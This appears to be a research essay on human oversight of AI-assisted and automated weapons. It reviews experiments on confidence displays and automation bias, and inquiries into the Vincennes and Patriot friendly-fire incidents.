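A confidence display can improve decisions only if people have something better to do when confidence is low. Suppose a drone identifies vehicles correctly 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% in fog, and the two are equally common. Without a display, an operator who is right 75% of the time in any weather does best by ignoring the drone. With a display, the operator can follow the drone in clear weather and overrule it in fog, which raises accuracy to 82.5%. But if the operator is also right only 50% of the time in fog, the best possible accuracy is 70% with or without the display.

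*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study with this problem. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept the AI's high-confidence recommendations but did not improve their decisions overall, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In the pothole experiment, by contrast, people did much better than the drone during the storm.

A weapon's operator has an advantage over people solving puzzles, because the operator can refuse an attack without knowing what the vehicle is. The operator can also wait or ask for another look, if those options are still open. Participants in Conlon and colleagues' study could similarly press an abort button, and did so more often when the robot reported its confidence. This is some reason to show the success estimate and the options together, although nobody seems to have tested the combination against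 either one alone.

The quality of the confidence score also matters. In Warmsley and colleagues' experiment, better self-assessment by the machine helped even though its classifier had not improved. But they changed both the score and when the machine asked for help, so their result doesn't fully explain why Ingram and colleagues found no effect.

Practice may also affect how well people use a confidence display. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had 28 approaches to learn what the display meant, while the pothole experiment lasted at most eight and a half minutes. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people might have learned to use the indicator with more time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also summarises work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that the accuracy people observe affects whether they accept AI advice more than the AI's stated confidence does. Weapon operators may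 see few outcomes, and an operator who has watched ten successful strikes may discount a warning about the eleventh.

Operators might also differ from the volunteers in most of these studies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Both groups identified a military target and could revise their answer after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Military education may be the reason, but the comparison can't prove it.

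### More trust can mean worse reliance

Several of these studies asked people how much they trusted the system, but an effective display should sometimes lower trust. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) say in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report, that revealing more about an unreliable system should make people trust it less.

Suppose a drone proposes 100 attacks and 20 are mistakes. A reassuring display could raise an operator's trust and persuade them to approve 95 attacks instead of 80, but at least 15 of those 95 would be mistakes. If the operator instead approved 78 of the 80 good attacks and refused 18 of the 20 mistakes, they might well report less trust in the drone but would be relying on it much more appropriately.

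The experiments also showed that trust and performance do not always rise together. Conlon and colleagues found fewer failures but no significant increase in trust. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, at 48.8%. Warmsley and colleagues found more trust along with better reliance, but they treat the extra trust as a by-product and warn that inflating it could lead to over-reliance.

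Some of the confusion comes from how researchers measure trust and reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that studies of calibrated trust and of appropriate reliance often use much the same measure, such as how often people follow the AI. That measure can't distinguish good reliance from bad unless researchers also know when the AI was right. Asking users whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't solve this. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* used users' own ratings of their calibration because it had no measure of system performance, and it acknowledges that poorly calibrated trust can also produce high reliance.

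### The US Army's three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues divide the information that an operator needs about an autonomous system into three levels. For the radar drone, they might look like this:

| Level | Information | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What the system is doing and intends to do | "Preparing to dive at the vehicle by the bridge" |
| 2 | Why, and under what constraints | "Raised mast matches a radar; approaching from the north to avoid houses" |
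| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Likely to disable the radar; wind near the bridge unknown" |

The success estimate belongs to level 3. Chen and colleagues say that an operator who is short of time may need only levels 1 and 3. Leaving out level 2 is risky for a weapon, because the reason given there lets an operator notice that the mast belongs to a crane.

*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) reviews two experiments based on the model. University participants supervised simulated air, ground and sea vehicles protecting a coastal military base. In each two-minute trial, the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. In three out of eight trials, new information the software didn't have made plan B the better choice.

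In the first experiment, participants chose better when the software gave its reasons as well as its plans. Adding predictions, with some information about uncertainty, did not improve their choices further but made them trust the software more. The second experiment separated predictions from uncertainty, and participants did best when they saw both. Hollow circles marked the uncertain predictions, and yellow text at the same height on the screen gave the cause of the uncertainty.

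The researchers had also redesigned the screen between the two experiments. In the first version, participants had to compare pie charts one after another and hardly used the map. The new version put both plans on the same scales. Cha and colleagues conclude that the layout matters as well as the information, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much the layout and the information each contributed.

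More information also takes effort to read, and Chen and colleagues expected it to increase workload. Mercado and colleagues, who ran the first experiment, found no increase in workload or response time. But their participants had two minutes to compare two plans, and the result could be very different for an operator with six seconds to judge an attack. Cha and colleagues themselves warn that the amount of information in the later design might harm performance.

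### Percentages, ranges, colours and words

The two Army reports also review research on how to display uncertainty. Most of it comes from other tasks, such as air traffic control and betting on basketball games.

| Format | Example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | "95%" | For moderate probabilities, people decided no better than with words, and sometimes worse |
| Frequency | "19 out of 20" | Improved reasoning about probabilities in some studies but not in others |
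| Range | "75% to 99%" | In air traffic control, graphical limits around speed and heading worked better than a single probability |
| Colour band | Green, yellow or red | Under heavy demands, performance fell less when colours showed how reliable the information was |
| Faded or blurred icon | A half-visible hostile symbol | People identified contacts better with degraded icons alone than with icons and probabilities |

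People are particularly bad at reading percentages close to 0 or 100. The change from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100, so an operator who treats the two as equivalent accepts five times as many failures. Showing "Fails 1 time in 20" instead of "95%" might make the difference easier to see, but results for frequencies are mixed, so this would need testing.

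Colours are quick to read but hide differences within each band. If green starts at 85%, an attack that fails one time in seven looks the same as one that fails one time in 100. A range shows how uncertain an estimate from 20 trials is, but takes longer to read. Verbal warnings did best in the pothole experiment, possibly because they referred to the choice people were making. Such warnings would probably work less well if they appeared before every attack.

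Wording the same estimate as a chance of success or a chance of failure can also change decisions. People tend to take more risks when they think about avoiding losses than when they think about gains, so Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays show the chance of mission success. This may be good advice for choosing a supply route, but a weapon's interface would also have to separate the kinds of failure, for example with "81 in 100 destroy the radar, 8 miss, 11 hit another vehicle", if the data supported those numbers.

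Operators' limited attention constrains every format. In the pothole experiment, the sounds of the drone and the storm may have masked the warning tone. One design that Chen and colleagues review combines five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single icon. The icon is compact but hard to learn, and it can look almost the same in two quite different situations.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a display much closer to a weapon interface. Pilots wearing virtual-reality headsets supervised software that flew a fighter in a dogfight, and could take over at any time. The display showed an estimate such as "75% chance of win in next 30 seconds", shortened to "W30: 75", and a marker showing whether the aircraft was on the offensive or defensive. The pilots found the marker useful, and some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The win estimate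 was hard to compute, and the designers concluded that it had to be reliable to be useful. They also had to slow the display down, because the software reassessed the fight several times a second. These are early impressions, and there are no published figures on whether the pilots took over at the right moments.

### When explanations weaken control

An interface could also try to explain the AI's reasoning, for example with a dashboard showing which features of an image led it to identify a radar. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) accepts that this can help. She cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people took over from the system. But she gives several reasons why explanations could also weaken an operator's control.

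Many explanations make sense mainly to machine-learning experts. Others are easy to follow but reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works, or persuade the operator to accept a target that needs more checking. Two operators may interpret the same explanation differently. In combat, reading an explanation also takes time the operator needs to look at the target.

Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that these problems are most serious when people can't check an explanation. AI-written explanations helped with logic questions, perhaps because people could check each step against the text. On the visual puzzles, the explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Similarly, "raised mast" is a useful explanation if the operator can see the mast in a recent picture, but if the picture is too blurred to check, the operator could mistake a guess for evidence.

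Puscas also criticises displays that give, say, an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. The operator doesn't know whether 87% is enough to attack, or what the other 13% means. The word "legitimate" is another problem because it implies that the software has already made a legal judgment.

Explanations can also change who gets the blame. Puscas warns that if a system appeared fully transparent, responsibility for an error might fall entirely on the operator, since nobody can hold the AI accountable. After a wrongful strike, investigators could point out that the screen had displayed the reason, the probability and a warning, even if the operator had only six seconds to read them.

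## Experiments on automation bias and over-trust

An operator who relies on a machine can make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice. For example, the drone labels a milk tanker as a radar truck, and the operator approves the attack even though the picture shows a tanker. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a bus that the drone's software failed to detect. If the operator has only a veto, both errors look the same from outside, because in each case the operator does nothing and the drone attacks.

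Automation bias can lead to either error. Over-trust means relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and under-trust is the reverse. Complacency is the narrower problem of checking the machine too rarely. A complacent operator doesn't look at the picture, while an operator with automation bias may look, see a tanker and still believe a label that says otherwise. Researchers who record only which button the operator pressed often can't tell the two apart.

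Following a machine can also be reasonable, and whether it counts as bias depends on what the operator could have checked. Suppose the operator identifies 75% of vehicles correctly, the drone identifies 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the drone is right three times out of four, so the operator should usually believe it. But if the picture is clear enough for the operator to be right 95% of the time, the drone is right in only about a third of their disagreements.

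### Better on average, worse when the aid is wrong

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. As Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, the students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

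| Events | Average correct with aid | Average correct without aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong instructions | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. This is a net improvement if all errors matter equally. But a wrong strike usually matters more than a missed target, so an aid for a weapon could raise the average score and still do more harm than good.

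All but one of the aided students followed at least one wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six. Cummings writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that students "almost always followed" the wrong instructions. That is an exaggeration, since they followed about two thirds of them on average.

The aided students also underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two explanations for the bias, mental short cuts and over-trust. The short-cut explanation fits these students better, because they underestimated the aid and followed it anyway. Telling them its true reliability would only have given them more reason to follow it.

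In the early 2000s, Cummings tested a task much closer to a weapon interface. Sixty-four engineering students had to choose which in-flight Tomahawk cruise missile to redirect to a new target. After about 90 minutes of training, they worked from a printed table of missiles, targets and the time left to decide. In one of their two trials, icons on the table ranked the three possible choices. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that made the ranking algorithm's recommendation wrong because the algorithm couldn't take it into account.

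Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but not significantly more accurately. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong, and didn't take significantly longer over those decisions. Some of the mistakes may have come from having extra intelligence to weigh, rather than from the icons. Each student made only one decision with the icons, so the experiment is fairly weak evidence of how large the bias is.

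### Reversing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone missions, one with 135 students and one with 423 online volunteers. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

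| | Students | Online volunteers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed, so the loss of accuracy over all 12 trials was about half the loss on trials where it disagreed, or roughly 9 and 12 percentage points. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online volunteers changed 67.9% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. An ordinary weapon interface could probably influence operators about as much.

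Deferring to the robot was more reasonable than it looks from these figures. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and the online volunteers rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone who believed that should have switched. The robot's disagreements were also weak evidence of a fault, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have noticed one because the robot disagreed half the time. Participants saw about six disagreements in 12 trials, and someone who was right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that was right 80% of the time on four or five. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was competent, although it had told them it was fallible and they had no record of its performance.

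In both experiments, people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot could more easily dissuade them from killing than persuade them to kill. This is somewhat reassuring for a weapon that needs approval to attack, but less so for one that attacks unless the operator objects.

People may be as open to advice from other people as to advice from robots. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months in command exercises. They then judged how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

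The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes show influence rather than error. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds only because they were asked twice. But the results suggest that replacing the machine with a human adviser wouldn't by itself make operators more independent.

### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

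Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

The advice was often right, so switching to it was not necessarily bias. Participants averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answers. The study also had few experts, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

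People who did badly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introduced one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. A short briefing on AI might still make a complete beginner more prone to bias. The survey can't show whether it would, because it compared different people and didn't train anyone.

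Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to the West Point cadets. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the matched civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages are out of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

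The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, so something else, possibly military training, probably contributed.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that this was more common than following wrong advice. That figure is probably too high. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice. The analysis included 1,592, so it seems to have covered trials in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already right, and to have counted them as rejections because no one changed their answer.

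### Why people stop checking

Accepting an instruction takes almost no effort compared with checking a gauge. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) argues that fluent recommendations, particularly from language models, also reduce the effort people put into thinking of an alternative. Another 2026 review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. The saved effort may not improve performance on other tasks. Skitka's aided students followed the moving target no more accurately than the unaided students, and found the tasks just as difficult.

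Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experiment showed that wrong advice can have a strong effect when it follows correct advice.

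| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no group that saw errors from the start, so it doesn't show how much the first ten suggestions mattered.

**Time pressure and divided attention.** Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had less time and aircraft that were harder to see, so the two effects can't be separated. In another experiment, on planning Tomahawk strikes, people turned to the automation significantly more often under time pressure, though their problem-solving strategies didn't change significantly. Having several tasks makes checking harder, but it can't fully explain Skitka's results, because students without the aid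 had the same joystick, gauges and map and missed an average of 0.18 of the six events, compared with 2.44 for students with the aid.

Tired operators may also be more confident in their mistakes. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), participants looked for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software didn't improve detection when participants were alert, but their detection with it didn't decline when they were tired. Fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms, so an operator's confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy late in a shift.

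**Diffused responsibility.** People often do less when someone else shares the job. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. A machine could have a similar effect. In the flight simulator, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Cummings worries that a weapon's interface could also act as a "moral buffer", letting people distance themselves from what they are doing.

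An operator who rarely identifies vehicles without a label may get worse at it from lack of practice, and then has a better reason to follow the label. The flight, missile, robot and aircraft experiments were all too short to measure this decline.

### From volunteers to trained crews

Most of these participants had minutes or hours of training and knew that nobody could die. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. Trained crews should be better at recognising targets and know more about how their equipment fails. The cadets' results and the experienced radiologists' smaller losses both suggest such skill and knowledge would help.

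Training doesn't remove the problem, since even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

Crews may also get much longer runs of correct advice than the participants in these experiments did, which makes bias worse. Skitka's aid made 12 errors in 100 events, and Holbrook and colleagues' robot was no better than a coin toss, whereas a fielded system might be wrong only once in 500 cases. The percentages from the experiments therefore can't predict how often a crew would approve a wrong target, and they may be either too high or too low. The experiments do establish that people can follow a machine even when accurate instruments in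 front of them contradict it.

Interviews with crews can't fully replace experiments on automation bias. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-style automation on professional pilots, the pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that hadn't been there. After a strike, an operator might likewise sincerely recall a radar mast that never appeared on the screen, so investigators would need a recording of what the interface displayed.

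### What the remedies achieve and cost

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students in a similar simulator. Training about the two errors and how to avoid them reduced the average number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of events they missed. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the screen had a significant effect.

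This supports teaching crews how a system fails, although the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Such training takes no time during an attack, but it could make crews trust the system too little if they learn to expect failures much more often than they occur.

#### Making operators think first

Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment recorded their own judgement before seeing the robot's advice, but still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Because all the participants recorded a judgement first, the experiment can't show whether they would have deferred even more without this step. The step does leave a record of when the advice changed someone's mind. However, an operator with six seconds to judge an attack could use up all that time making an independent identification.

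Holbrook and colleagues also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which means designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept advice. The interface can make people wait for a recommendation, or show it only on request. These methods reduced over-trust when people planned healthy meals. They also cause delay, which could be dangerous when the operator has a veto. If the interface disabled the operator's controls for three seconds while the drone continued its attack, the pause would only reduce the operator's chance to stop it, so an enforced pause has to delay the attack too.

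Designers can also remove the recommendation. After the missile-retargeting experiment, Cummings planned a new prototype that would list the missiles able to reach the target without marking the best one. The computer would still calculate things such as fuel, and the operator would weigh intelligence that the computer couldn't use. Sarter and Schroeder, who studied pilots dealing with ice, similarly recommended displays that show the aircraft's condition rather than recommend actions, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In their study, pilots without the aid did better than those with it when its advice was wrong, but worse when its advice was right. In the missile experiment, removing the recommendation also made decisions slower.

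Conti and Romeo (2025) reviewed research on automation bias and, according to Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs actively encourage users to think critically and check for themselves. The failure of the "Verify" prompt suggests that a reminder isn't enough. The earlier trials found that showing the machine's confidence doesn't reliably help either.

#### Accountability and a second reviewer

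Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. Cummings describes a study from 2000 in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required participants in a flight simulation to justify their strategies and results. These participants made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they held professional pilots accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

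Professional pilots, and perhaps weapon crews, presumably already expect to answer for mistakes, so an extra demand for accountability may have little effect. Accountability might also encourage operators to make the choice that is easiest to defend. If investigators question every refusal but rarely question an approval that matched the software's advice, operators will have a reason to approve.

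A second reviewer takes another person's time, and Skitka found no benefit from one. Students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or about 54%. If two people had checked independently at that rate, both would have missed only about 29% of the wrong instructions, but pairs did no better than students working alone. However, the second student also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the first could press the buttons, so the second was more like a busy co-pilot than a dedicated reviewer.

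A reviewer who saw the picture without the software's label or the first operator's answer would be more independent, though both people might still make the same mistake if the picture were poor. Cummings, by contrast, recommends involving as few people as possible so that responsibility doesn't become diffuse. One way to reconcile the two would be to have one person identify the vehicle and the other search the road for civilians. The search matters because the drone's software may not flag the bus, and neither training nor prompts helped Skitka's students notice events that their aid had missed.

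## Failures of human control in fielded systems

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, displays and missiles. At least two crew members had consoles that showed the airliner climbing, but the captain heard that it was descending towards his ship. In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's reports with the ship's recordings.

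| | What crew members reported | What the investigation found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code of the kind airliners use |
| Altitude | Falling | Rising from take-off until the missiles hit |
| Route | Turning into an attack position | Inside its air route, about three miles from the centreline |

The code came from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers. The operator had to move the query area manually to follow the aircraft, but he left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered instead.

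The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer kept announcing that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. The large screens the captain relied on couldn't show altitude in real time, and his attention was on a gun battle with small Iranian boats.

The captain knew about the aircraft for roughly four minutes, but General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that he had less than a minute to decide. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. The ship had already sent repeated radio warnings and pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, with no response. The captain had also planned to fire at 20 miles but let the aircraft come closer. No friendly aircraft was available to look at it, so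 he could only keep waiting or shoot.

Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. Medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread evidence to fit that expectation. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* instead says the captain asked about the aircraft by an old track number, which the computer had reassigned to a US jet that really was descending. The 1988 inquiry had ruled out a track mix-up over the data link, so the two official accounts are hard to reconcile.

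#### Whether the right altitude would have mattered

Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one fact would have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Their disagreement comes down to how sure the captain already was, and how often an attacker would be climbing at that point. With invented figures, and assuming that a departing airliner always climbs, the chance that the aircraft was hostile would change like this:

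| Chance before seeing the climb | If 1 in 10 attackers would be climbing | If half would be climbing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% |

If the captain was already 90% sure and believed that attackers often climb, he might have fired anyway. Otherwise, knowing the correct altitude should have made him hesitate.

Showing altitude on the large screen looks like the interface change most likely to have saved the airliner, although it is an inference that any change would have done so. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Fogarty recommended this change and that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised modified displays. A countdown to the last moment for firing might also have helped. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, so it would have come only about a mile closer during a ten-second check of its altitude.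 Showing the chance of hitting the aircraft would not have helped, even though the estimate would have been high and correct.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto shots. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

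In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They queried its IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

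The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that could have identified the aircraft. The Army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

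The board also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A display showing how long they could safely wait would therefore probably have helped, though this too is inference. The crew would still have needed training that treated waiting as a real option, and waiting could have been fatal if the aircraft had actually been a missile.

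A success estimate could have made things worse. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. An estimate based on that record would have encouraged the crew to fire, but it would have left out how rare enemy missiles were compared with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If Patriot had wrongly flagged one sortie in 1,000 as a threat, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine correct ones.

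**The F/A-18.** After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes what happened next.

Radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

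Hawley doesn't say how many seconds the director had. Operators could still abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought the director had enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

This is probably the case where a clearer list of options would have helped most. If the control had read "Ready: launchers will fire automatically", the director would have known that his order was an order to attack. This is an inference, since he may have known what the order meant in calmer moments and forgotten. A success estimate would have been meaningless, because the computer would have been calculating the chance of hitting a missile that wasn't there.

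### Similar machines in the Army and the Navy

The CSET report on automation bias compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which have very similar modes, ranging from manual identification of each track to firing unless a person intervenes. The two services taught people to use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics faulted Patriot training for rote drills. The Navy had several sailors work on identifying a track even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and a 1991 manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment could malfunction.

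The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a computer that was wrong. The Vincennes crew believed one another even though their computer had the right altitude. Automation bias fits the first case much better than the second, so a designer who guarded only against too much trust in machines would have missed the Vincennes crew's error.

CSET overstates Aegis's abilities, however, when it says the system identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The system provided the altitude, speed and transponder code, and people had to work out the type.

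The comparison can't isolate the effect of organisation, because it rests on a few disasters 15 years apart, one of them during a gun battle. But the inquiries point to specific organisational causes. The Vincennes' captain had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer responsible for double-checking the reports. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

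The Army later taught Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened their training, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### Whether air defence has made weak control normal

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, see these failures as part of a wider pattern. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as militaries automated more tasks, operators went from active control to passive supervision and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Governments came to accept this as appropriate without saying so, which weakens the talks on meaningful human control.

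Bode and Watts want international law to require three things of operators besides the ability to abort: they must understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions. The operators who fired on the Tornado arguably fell short on all three. Their training had not focused on false alarms, they had a narrow view of the airspace, and the Army had taught them to trust the system.

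Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, accepts that a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once might be overwhelmed without a high level of it. Close human control could lead to deaths in such an attack, which is a good reason to build an automatic mode. That risk does not justify how the Army used the mode in 2003, when Patriot had nine missiles to engage in 30 days.

Another possible reply is that bad development, rather than automation itself, causes these accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues this with case studies that include the Vincennes and 2003 Patriot incidents. It also describes an earlier Patriot accident, in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a fix but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US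 advocacy group ARI, also treats such risks as design problems and recommends certification before the military awards a contract. Bode and Watts could accept most of this and still say that operators lack control of the systems they actually have.

Bode and Watts's claim about an unspoken norm is harder to establish. Disasters can't show how often operators control these systems well, and the US military didn't simply accept weak control after 2003. The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement. They acknowledge such changes but object that nobody reconsidered whether adding more automation was appropriate. The incidents in Hawley's later tests suggest the changes were not enough.

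### Lavender and the 10% error rate

More recent controversies mostly involve decision aids, which propose targets or help produce intelligence but don't fire weapons. People still order each attack, so these cases are evidence about human review rather than autonomous weapons.

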